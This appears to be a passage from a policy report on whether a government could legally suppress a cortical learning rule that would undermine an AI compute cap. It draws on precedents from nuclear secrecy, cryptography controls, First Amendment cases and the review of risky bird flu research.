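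The Commission's first plan was to offer companies access to government secrets in return for their own technical data. Officials soon noticed that a company could avoid handing over its data by not asking for access. In 1961 the Commission therefore extended the terms to companies doing centrifuge work, whether or not they wanted access. By 1964 the government's contractors were well ahead of these companies, so the Commission proposed to stop sharing its centrifuge data with them and to draft a separate rule for secrets the companies produced themselves.

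Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, traced that rule through five years of revisions in a study commissioned by the House committee. In 1965 a Justice Department lawyer doubted that Congress had meant to give the Commission such sweeping power without mentioning it. Two years later the New York City Bar Association called the definition "fragile support" for so large a restriction on private people. When the Commission's lawyers narrowed the definitions to satisfy such critics, other members of its staff objected that the changes would let secrets out. The Commissioners sent the draft back for more legal study in 1969 and never issued it.

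Later that year KMS Industries, a company in Michigan, told the Commission that it was trying to produce fusion by firing lasers at small pellets of fuel. This could have produced energy, but it was also relevant to the design of hydrogen bombs. The Commission controlled the work by negotiating unpaid contracts that bound the company to secrecy. A KMS scientist, Keith Brueckner, applied for a patent on fuel pellets in July 1970, and the government kept the application secret for four years. But KMS could continue its research, and in 1974 it became the first laboratory to report fusion from a laser-driven pellet.

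The contracts worked because KMS came forward and agreed to sign. The government had much less power over someone who would not. Energy Department officials told the House committee that possessing Restricted Data was not a crime, and that they could not require a private researcher who had never had access to government secrets to submit work for clearance. Officials at the Justice Department and the FBI saw little chance of convicting private citizens, because they would have to prove intent or reason to expect harm. Representative Paul McCloskey asked whether the threat of the law was the department's real weapon, and its deputy general counsel replied that this "may very well be true". McCloskey thought this was unfair to honest scientists and would drive the best of them out of government laboratories, where the penalties were easier to apply.

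### Did secrecy slow the spread of the bomb?

The Soviet Union got its most useful information about the bomb from people the Americans had trusted with it. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, each gave Soviet agents descriptions of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of it. A ban on publication would not have stopped either man. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that without spies the Soviet Union would not have had a bomb until 1951 or 1952. He also concluded that a shortage of uranium did much to slow the project, since even with a stolen design the Soviets had to wait for reactors to make plutonium.

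The United States had also published some useful information. Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released the Smyth Report, which described the physics and organisation of the project but left out the engineering details. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted a clear limit on what its scientists could discuss in public. But other countries could learn from the report which ways of producing bomb material had succeeded. The Americans had spent heavily on several without knowing which would work.

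In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California tested how much protection the remaining secrets gave. For its Nth Country Experiment, it hired recent physics PhDs who knew nothing about weapons and asked them to design a working atomic bomb from unclassified sources. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing and the laboratory's experts told them what the result would have been. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, drew up a bomb design from public information. Zhang and Henderson note that he wanted to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium.

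These results do not show that secrecy was useless in the 1940s. The Livermore physicists knew that a bomb was possible, had two decades of declassified research to read, and were given experimental results without having to run the experiments. But by the 1960s, design would probably have been only a small part of the work of building a bomb for a country with good physicists.

The hydrogen bomb is a better test of how long an idea can be kept secret, because each country that tried to build one already had the materials and laboratories for an atomic bomb. American physicists found the key idea in 1951, and the government kept it secret until 1979.

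| Country | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test of the modern type | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 |

The gap tended to shrink, as the House Committee on Government Operations also noted, but France was an exception. Soviet physicists had the idea by 1954, three years after the Americans. Pierre Billaud, who worked on the French project, recalled that a colleague proposed the right idea in April 1967, but it was one of several. The project's leaders committed to it only after a British scientist confirmed in September that it was correct, and the successful test came eleven months later. So keeping an idea secret can delay a capable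 government by several years, and a hint about which idea works can end the delay. The evidence is thin, because five countries are a small sample and all of them could learn something from spies or from the fallout of other countries' tests.

Secrecy about how to produce the material may have mattered more. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist whom the Soviet Union had put to work on centrifuges after the war, returned to the West in 1956 and rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia. The United States then persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research in 1960. Classification kept the designs out of the journals for about fifteen years, but in the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch contractor, took designs home. He later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

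Nuclear policy has relied mainly on controlling material. According to the CERN Courier, Szilard and James Franck, another Manhattan Project scientist, warned during the war that the ideas could not stay secret and that many countries could build bombs if they could get fissionable material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 set up inspections of nuclear material, and the House committee thought the treaty in effect conceded that the know-how was already public.

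Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, and no terrorist group is known to have one. Mark and Scher suggest that secrecy may deserve some indirect credit. That is possible, but inspections, alliances and the expense of enrichment plants also worked against proliferation over the same decades, and the Nth Country Experiment suggests that bomb design was not the main obstacle for most countries.

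### Applying the rule to a learning algorithm

Mark and Scher compare computer chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. For a compute cap, it is more useful to compare a better learning rule to the centrifuge. A bomb design is useless without plutonium, so inspectors who control the plutonium can tolerate some leaked designs. The centrifuge frightened the Commission because it threatened control of the material itself. A better learning rule would likewise weaken the cap, which is the best argument for keeping one secret even if governments already control chips.

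But chips are harder to control than plutonium. Companies have installed millions of AI chips, and ordinary computers use similar ones. Every new bomb needs its own plutonium, but a developer can use the same chips for years, make up for a shortage by running them longer, and copy a finished model almost for free.

Computation would gradually become less scarce. A gaming graphics card that sustains 5 × 10¹³ operations a second would need over 600 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the cap in the MIRI draft. A tenfold better learning rule would reduce this to about 63 years, which is still impractical. A thousand such cards would need seven or eight months without the rule and about three weeks with it, if they could exchange data fast enough, which consumer cards do badly. At the start of a long pause, the scarcity of large clusters would still provide much of the protection. As cheap computers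 improved, secrecy would have to provide more of it, and by then other people would have had more time to find the same rule.

Legislators would also have to define what is secret. They could copy the nuclear law and define it by subject, for example as all data about how synapses in the cortex change during learning. This would have made the 2025 experiments on mouse dendrites secret as soon as the researchers analysed them, along with much work on memory, addiction and epilepsy that has no use in AI. Or they could define it by effect, as any method that cuts training computation at least tenfold. Few findings would qualify, but a neuroscientist, unlike a physicist working with uranium in 1950, could not know that his work was covered until someone tested it.

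McMahon's original distinction between results and techniques would not help either, because a description of how the cortex corrects its errors is both a scientific result and the technique an engineer would use.

The Commission's list of open subjects suggests a better approach. An agency could declare brain recordings, anatomy and disease models open from the start, and keep secret only the results of testing brain-derived learning rules in artificial networks above a certain size. Scientists would know when their work had to be secret, and most would never do such work. But a published recording might contain enough information for an outsider to find the learning rule and run the test.

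Secrecy would also start much later in the field's development than it did for fission. When physicists began withholding papers in 1940, their field was about a year old and had produced roughly a hundred papers. Neuroscientists have studied how synapses change for half a century, and theorists have already published many candidate learning rules, so an AI developer may mostly need to learn which one is right. Like the French in 1967, the developer could save years if someone told them. A government would have to hide the fact that a rule had been confirmed as well as the rule itself, and avoid revealing either by suddenly silencing the laboratories that study apical dendrites.

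The government could enforce nuclear secrecy because it owned all fissionable material in the country until 1964 and paid for most of the research. FAS's *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?* argues that classification is relatively ineffective when the government does not control the information. Neuroscientists can buy the mice and microscopes they need. The government could attach conditions to its grants, and Flourish might accept a contract like the one KMS signed, but Astera is committed to publishing and does not need federal money.

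The existing Act would not cover a learning algorithm, because a learning algorithm concerns neither weapons nor fissionable material. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act may well cover nuclear weapons information that an AI model generates, even if the model pieced it together from public sources. If someone could extract such information from a model whose weights are public, the weights might be secret from the moment of training. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to classify AI research and that Congress would have to grant it explicitly.

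A new American law would apply mainly to people within reach of American courts. Szilard's first attempt at secrecy failed because one group in Paris published, and neuroscientists now record from the cortex in dozens of countries. In 1960 the United States had to persuade only a few allied governments to classify centrifuge research, but keeping learning rules secret would require every country with a capable neuroscience laboratory to adopt and enforce a similar law.

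## Can the law stop scientists from publishing an algorithm?

In the United States, the government would have to persuade a judge to block a paper on a cortical learning rule. It would probably fail unless it could show that the rule made AI training much cheaper. It would have more power over scientists it funds or has under contract. The closest precedent is cryptography, the mathematics of codes, which American officials tried to control from the 1970s to the 1990s. Anyone with a computer could use a new code after reading about it, and the same is true of a learning rule.

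### The cryptography dispute

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. In the new scheme each person has two related keys and publishes one. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, found a practical version, known as RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

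The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. According to Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, the agency feared that published research would hamper its intelligence work. The researchers thought that a society dependent on computers would need good codes.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote from his home address to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was planning a symposium with several papers on codes. He warned that the speakers and the institute might be breaking the law on arms exports, which treated cryptography as a munition. The IEEE went ahead, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). Some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them, and the government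 took no action. A Senate inquiry later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

The government's next attempt did have legal force. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency can have the Patent Office order an inventor not to disclose the contents of a patent application, even if the inventor has never worked for the government. The agency's head only has to believe that disclosure would harm national security, and the Patent Office cannot refuse. The House Committee on Government Operations counted more than 4,000 such orders in force throughout the 1960s and most of the 1970s, and found that no court had ever reviewed whether one was justified.

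In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by its professor George Davida. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described the device to anyone except federal agents. A group in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. After protests in the press, officials lifted the first order in June 1978 and the second in October. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said the Davida order was a mistake by middle managers, because the material had already appeared in print. He had approved the scrambler order himself after his reviewers disagreed, because he thought doubtful cases should be decided in favour of national security.

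The Act would rarely affect a learning rule, because it applies only when someone seeks a patent. Inman acknowledged that Davida could have published in a journal without any question of a secrecy order. Neuroscientists seldom try to patent a description of how synapses change, and a company that wanted to keep the rule for itself could treat it as a trade secret. A Navy lawyer told Congress in 1950 that he could give anyone a barrel of a new ship's paint and defy them to copy it, but that the patent application was a book that contained the complete story. A scientific paper on a learning rule would also give readers the full details.

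Inman wanted authority like that in the Atomic Energy Act. The House committee found no legal basis for treating private cryptographic ideas as born secret, and Congress did not pass a 1980 bill that would have let the Secretary of Defense forbid publication of information about items on the munitions list. Inman himself told the committee that policing ideas would be extraordinarily difficult and that regulation would work only if the researchers agreed to it.

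He therefore tried persuasion. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a nine-member study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. It proposed instead that authors send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return them promptly and explain, as far as it could, any cuts or delays it requested. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or do what the agency asked.

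By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under this system. It objected to two and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein thought the arrangement suited cryptography because the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also understood the mathematics because it used it in its own work. But the agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through while the journal was already handling it. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented because he expected a voluntary system to become compulsory. He also argued that theory and application are hard to separate in computer science, where a programmer can turn an abstract procedure into a working machine overnight.

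Neuroscience is a far larger field than cryptography, and no agency uses cortical learning rules the way the NSA used codes. Reviewers could perhaps manage the much smaller number of papers that compare a brain-derived rule with backpropagation. But they would depend on authors submitting their work voluntarily, and an organisation committed to open release, such as Astera, would have little reason to do so.

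### What the controls delayed

The controls hardly slowed academic research. MIT held back copies of the RSA paper for a few months in 1977 while its lawyers considered Meyer's letter, then mailed them to thousands of people who had asked for one. An editor of *Cryptologia* told the House committee that the NSA had caused the journal to lose three articles in its first three years. One was his own, on how Polish mathematicians had attacked the German Enigma machine before the Second World War. He had asked the agency to reply in about two weeks, but it took three months to ask him not to publish. In 1989 the NSA persuaded Xerox not to release a paper on ciphers by its employee Ralph Merkle, but somebody passed a copy to a programmer, who posted it on the internet.

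Secrecy lasted longer when only a few people knew a result and all of them agreed to keep it secret. In the 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the government's standard for unclassified data. IBM told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the NSA's tests had revealed sensitive information, which the agency asked the company not to discuss. By 1974 IBM's team knew of a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had designed the cipher to resist it. Eli Biham and Shamir rediscovered the method around 1990. At GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, James Ellis had the idea of public-key cryptography in 1970, six years before Diffie and Hellman published theirs, and Clifford Cocks found the equivalent of RSA in 1973, four years before the MIT group.

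These estimates of how long independent rediscovery takes are useful, but they come from only three cases, all involving employees who had accepted secrecy as part of their jobs. A university laboratory has visitors, students and conference talks, so it would probably be worse at keeping a secret.

The export rules affected products most. For much of the 1990s American companies could not easily sell strong encryption abroad, so web browsers for foreign customers used 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by trying possible values on about 250 workstations. The 128-bit keys in the American versions had about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

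But foreigners could still get strong encryption, because the mathematics was public. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. The rules let people export source code (the human-readable form of a program) as a printed book, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages to rebuild a later version of PGP.

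President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's milder controls at the end of 1996. In January 2000, new rules let companies export most retail products after a technical review, and let people post freely available source code online if they notified the government. Much web software still supported the weak export keys, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and servers into using them.

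Controls on products worked for a while because companies have offices and want to sell openly. Someone evading a compute cap would need only the paper and the ability to program the algorithm, without an office or open sales.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and the press. Judges enforce it most strictly against prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before publication, and presume any such order is unconstitutional. In 1931 the Supreme Court suggested there might be an exception for facts such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

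The one case that tested the born-secret rule against this standard began in February 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no access to secret documents, had used published material and interviews to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent his article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical facts. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

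In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the trial judge, Warren (1979), doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build a bomb faster, which he counted as direct, immediate and irreparable harm. He was not persuaded that Morland's use of open sources made the article harmless, because Morland had needed skill to recognise which facts mattered, and the article contained concepts that Warren could not find in the public literature.

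Warren reasoned that if he wrongly silenced the magazine, the error could be corrected later, but if he wrongly allowed publication, the result might be nuclear war. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, because the government had no comparable statute in the Pentagon Papers case. He offered the two sides a panel of mediators, and on March 26 he barred publication of the disputed passages.

In September another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter by a different amateur researcher with much the same information, and the government gave up. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records the dismissal of the appeal. The magazine published the article in November, about six months later than planned (Parker 2009, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*).

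The constitutional question therefore remains open, but the case shows a practical weakness of court orders. By suing, the government revealed that Morland had the design substantially right, which readers could not have known from the article alone. A lawsuit over a learning rule would give AI developers a similar hint that the rule works.

### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote Snuffle, a program that turned a hash function (a method of scrambling data that is hard to reverse) into a cipher. The State Department told him that he needed an export licence to publish it. In 1996 a federal judge held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint on his speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, agreed, two to one. The judges reasoned that cryptographers write source code to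 explain their ideas to each other, and that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence.

The ruling has little force as precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could hear the case again, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. The panel had also limited its reasoning to source code and to that particular licensing system. A licensing law with clear criteria, quick decisions and a right to go to court might have survived.

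Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The ruling is still binding, but only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. It also let judges consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, and it left the lower court to decide Junger's challenge to the export rules on encryption.

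Since then, judges have often allowed the government to regulate code for what it does. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order that barred a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. In 2008 a judge refused to throw out charges against an engineer accused of exporting software that simulates nuclear reactors, although the engineer argued that code is speech.

Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which nobody reads as an argument. On that reasoning, an emulation laboratory's paper on its learning rule would have strong protection, while its fitted model of cortex, which consists largely of numbers, would have less. If the fitted model could learn, the government might lawfully suppress the file containing the rule but not the paper explaining it. Suppressing the file would help very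 little, because a competent programmer could rebuild the rule from the paper.

### Would a paper on a learning rule meet the test?

Mark and Scher argue that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint as soon as the government tried to enforce it. Classification alone would not justify blocking publication, since the Pentagon Papers were already classified when newspapers obtained them and the Supreme Court still allowed their publication. Mark and Scher expect judges to protect academic research strongly and commercial research perhaps less. The government would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm with hard evidence. The hydrogen bomb's destructive power was well known when the government tried to block an article about it in 1979, but Mark and Scher could point to no comparable demonstration for AI in 2025. They also found no precedent for restraining speech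 because of a speculative danger, even one of extinction.

This seems broadly right, although the test is less settled than they suggest. The phrase comes from Stewart's separate opinion, which only one other justice joined. Warren also showed how loosely a judge can apply it, since the foreign bomb in his case was years away and no particular country was building it.

If the government sued to stop a laboratory from posting a paper on a cortical learning rule, and the scientists had only recordings from mice, the government would almost certainly lose. It could not show the judge that the rule produces a large gain in AI performance until somebody had tested it in artificial networks.

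With evidence of a tenfold gain, the case would be much closer, because a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft could match a training run at the cap in weeks instead of years. That threat is far more immediate than any foreign country's bomb. Someone else would have to break the law before any harm was done, but that was also true of Morland's article.

However, a defence lawyer could fairly point out that even after two years, a hidden group with such a cluster and the better rule would have done the equivalent of about 10²⁵ operations, less than companies used for their largest models before the pause. The paper would weaken the pause without itself causing a catastrophe. The lawyer could add that governments could repair much of the damage by cutting the cap tenfold. The government would have to reply that its margin of safety was already small, that the effects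 of several such discoveries would multiply, and that the smaller clusters banned by a lower cap would be too hard to find. These fears are reasonable, but they make the harm from any one paper less direct.

A statute would improve the government's chances. If Congress had approved a pause treaty and defined the forbidden information, a judge could rely on Congress's findings, as Warren did. Judges also defer to the government on national security. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching law and negotiation to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. But that law concerned help given to particular organisations, and the Court did not say that Congress could forbid someone to address the public.

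A judge would probably refuse to block publication of a newly discovered learning rule, but might grant a temporary order against one that the government had already shown to be powerful. The order would help only if officials heard about the paper in time. *The Progressive* sent its article to the government before publication, but a scientist can post a manuscript online without asking anyone.

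The government could instead punish scientists after they publish, which is easier to defend under the First Amendment. That might deter some scientists, but it could not make the algorithm secret again. Mark and Scher note that prosecutors often avoid trials over secrets because the evidence may reveal others, so officials tend to deal with leaks through internal discipline. A university scientist without a security clearance is not subject to that discipline.

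Even after Congress authorised an agency to classify AI research, the agency would also need time to write rules defining which findings were covered. Mark and Scher describe a normal process with up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 180 days of public comment, and up to 90 days of further review. That could take most of a year, not counting the drafting, so they want Congress to exempt the agency from much of the process.

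### Grants, contracts and export rules

The government can avoid most of these difficulties when scientists have agreed to its terms. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a contract against Frank Snepp, a former intelligence officer who had published a book about Vietnam without submitting it for the review he had promised. He had to give up his earnings from the book, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that it contained no classified information. A scientist with a security clearance could sign the same kind of contract before joining a government emulation project.

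The US government also put conditions on cryptographers' research grants. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American basic research, told Adleman that it would not pay for part of his proposal because the NSA wanted to fund that work itself. Adleman refused the NSA's money because he feared it would want to classify his results. In December the NSF approved his grant with a new clause that required him to report any results that might need classifying and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the clause and negotiated different wording for Rivest's grant.

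The law limits what a grant or contract can require. In 1991 a federal judge struck down a contract clause requiring Stanford researchers to get government permission before publishing preliminary findings on an artificial heart device. He found the clause too vague and treated it as an unlawful restraint on speech, even though Stanford could have declined the contract. A clause about learning rules would therefore need precise terms and a short deadline for government review.

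In 1985 President Reagan restricted such clauses further with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Officials had worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through universities, but a National Academies panel found in 1982 that universities accounted for little of the loss. The directive adopted much of the panel's advice. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control over the results of federally funded fundamental research, the government must classify them. Otherwise agencies may not restrict their publication unless a statute provides for it.

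Under the directive, an agency that funded a plasticity laboratory on ordinary terms could not then ask it to hold back an unclassified paper. The agency would have to classify the result or let the laboratory publish it, and the general classification rules exclude basic research with no clear connection to national security. Later administrations have reaffirmed the policy, but because it is only a presidential directive, a president who had agreed to a pause could replace it in a day. The government also already attaches conditions to grants for dangerous biology. Neither the directive nor such conditions would apply to Flourish or Astera unless they took federal money.

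Export law is less useful than it looks. American rules treat telling a foreign national about controlled technology as an export to that person's country, even in an American laboratory. Officials have used such rules to restrict open scientific meetings inside the United States because foreigners might hear the talks, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). In February 1980 the Commerce Department tried to bar foreign scientists from a computing conference in California, but let them attend under conditions after the State Department objected. The penalties can be severe. J. Reece Roth, a University of Tennessee professor, was sentenced to four years in prison in 2009 after giving Chinese and Iranian students access to work on military drones.

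Roth was working under an Air Force contract that restricted the information. The export rules do not apply to published information, and they exempt technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers are free to publish. A university that lets a sponsor veto its papers can lose the exemption, and may then need licences before foreign students can join the project. Universities therefore have a strong reason to refuse the veto clauses that a government wanting secrecy would propose.

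Export controls would also apply to a learning rule only if it were on the control list. In 2018 the Commerce Department asked for advice on which emerging technologies to control, and its examples included brain modelling and brain-computer interfaces. It said it did not intend to extend its authority to fundamental research. If it listed cortical learning rules, it could require Flourish to get a licence before explaining an unpublished algorithm to a Chinese engineer. Flourish could still give the algorithm to American engineers, and anyone could still publish it in a journal.

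### Europe and China

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees that scientific research is free of constraint and separately protects freedom of expression. Governments may limit both rights by law if the limits are necessary and proportionate. The EU has no power to classify a private laboratory's work, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. Some national constitutions protect research more strongly than the Charter does. Germany's lists no exceptions, so the state can restrict research only to protect something else of constitutional importance, such as human life.

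The European Court of Human Rights, which covers the EU's members and other countries, allows orders against publication but examines them strictly. In 1991 it ruled on Britain's ban on newspaper reports about *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. It found the ban justified until an American publisher released the book, but not afterward. A European government that wanted to suppress a learning rule would therefore have to act before anyone published it elsewhere.

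Export law has come closest to stopping a European paper. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent *Science* his paper on making bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. He applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, reading the exemption for basic scientific research narrowly, but an appeal court set the decision aside in 2015 without settling the main question. The EU would have to add learning algorithms to its list of controlled items, which already included the virus, and would then face the same argument over whether a study of mouse cortex is basic research.

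China's government controls publication much more directly. Its state secrets law covers science and technology, and scientists may not publish what officials have classified. State Council rules from 2018 require researchers to give their institution the data from publicly funded work before submitting that work to a foreign journal, and forbid open sharing of data that involves state secrets or national security. Officials would not need to convince an independent judge that publication would cause immediate harm.

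China could therefore keep a learning rule out of foreign journals more easily than the United States or Europe. But Chinese secrecy law protects the state's advantage and does not stop approved institutions from using the findings they withhold. If a laboratory in Shanghai suddenly stopped publishing on plasticity, foreign governments could not tell whether officials had contained a discovery or passed it to an AI developer.

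## How does biology review dangerous findings, and would that suit neuroscience?

Biologists in the United States have worked under security review since 2012. Reviewers ask whether an experiment would make a germ or toxin more dangerous, preferably before it begins, and enforce their decisions mainly through federal grants. This method would suit neuroscience poorly, because its criteria concern germs and toxins, and nobody can list in advance the experiments that would reveal a powerful learning rule. But neuroscience has some of the same institutions, such as committees that approve animal experiments. The newest American policy also requires scientists to stop work after certain unexpected results and report them within 24 hours, and a similar rule would be useful during a pause.

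### The Fink report

Dual-use research of concern is life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. In 2001 Australian scientists who were trying to control wild mice reported that they had accidentally made a mouse virus that killed even some vaccinated animals. A committee could easily have approved their original proposal.

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, led by the MIT geneticist Gerald Fink, proposed that seven kinds of experiment be reviewed before they began, including experiments that would defeat a vaccine or help a disease spread. University biosafety committees, which already approved work with altered genes, would do the first screening, and journal editors would watch for problems at publication. The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could only give advice. Until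 2012 no federal policy required anyone to apply the seven categories.

Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, traces most of the categories in today's federal policy to the Fink report's list. The list has lasted because pathogens can become more dangerous in only a few ways, and those ways have changed little in twenty years.

### The bird flu papers

The main test of withholding findings came in 2011. Ron Fouchier, the virologist whose paper the Dutch government treated as an export, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*, and the US government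 asked the advisory board to review them.

In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details needed to repeat the work. It had never made such a request before. The editors were willing to consider it if the government could give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them, but officials could not build a system for this in time. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in Malta that September, and the full manuscripts had already gone to co-authors and reviewers.

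In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to this kind of work. The halt lasted about a year, and Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes the new federal rules that followed. During the halt, a World Health Organization meeting attended mostly by flu specialists favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The advisory board met again in March to review revised manuscripts and concluded that they would not immediately help anyone misuse the research. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

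The board's request therefore delayed the papers by about half a year, but everything its members had originally wanted to hide still became public. The request came too late, since the scientists had finished the experiments and many people knew the results. The moratorium worked better because only a few dozen people led the field and most of them knew one another, so they could agree to stop without a law.

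Withholding went more smoothly in 2013, when a California laboratory reported what it believed was a new type of botulinum toxin. The journal let the scientists leave out the genetic sequence until there was a treatment. Other laboratories later found that an existing antitoxin worked, and the sequence became public. Withholding was easier in this case because only one laboratory had the material, its scientists wanted to wait, and everyone knew that a treatment would end the secrecy. A learning rule has no antidote, but lowering the compute cap might serve a similar purpose, since a laboratory could hold back its paper until governments had lowered it.

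### From the 2012 policy to the 2026 ban

The first federal policy was issued in March 2012, while the bird flu papers were still under discussion. It required funding agencies to check their projects against a list of 15 dangerous agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, which were largely those on the Fink list. A second policy, in 2014, required universities to set up their own review bodies.

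In October 2014, after a series of accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. People call such work gain-of-function research, a term that also covers much harmless biology. The pause affected 21 NIH projects, and the agency later let ten of them continue.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, introduced a new framework. Agencies had to refer a proposal to HHS if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. A panel weighed the risks and benefits and made a recommendation, which the agency did not have to follow.

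In May 2024 the White House combined the two systems into one policy, to take effect a year later. It covered more studies than the old systems but was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to a *Science* report carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of lax rules, gave the policy an A minus when Zimmer and Mueller (2024) asked him. He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed by how little the public would learn about individual projects.

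President Trump signed an executive order on May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the order superseded the agency's version of the 2024 rules and that NIH would stop accepting applications for such research. The following month, NIH defined the forbidden work as research on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility", as quoted in the University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements* (2025). No replacement policy appeared by the deadline. Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the drafts, as saying he was very disappointed.

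The replacement is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20. It cancels the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, but it was not yet fully in operation in late November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects paused until the agency issues its own requirements. Guidance was due on November 17, and Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to November 16, still listed it as pending. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up the new review bodies.

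### Who decides, and when

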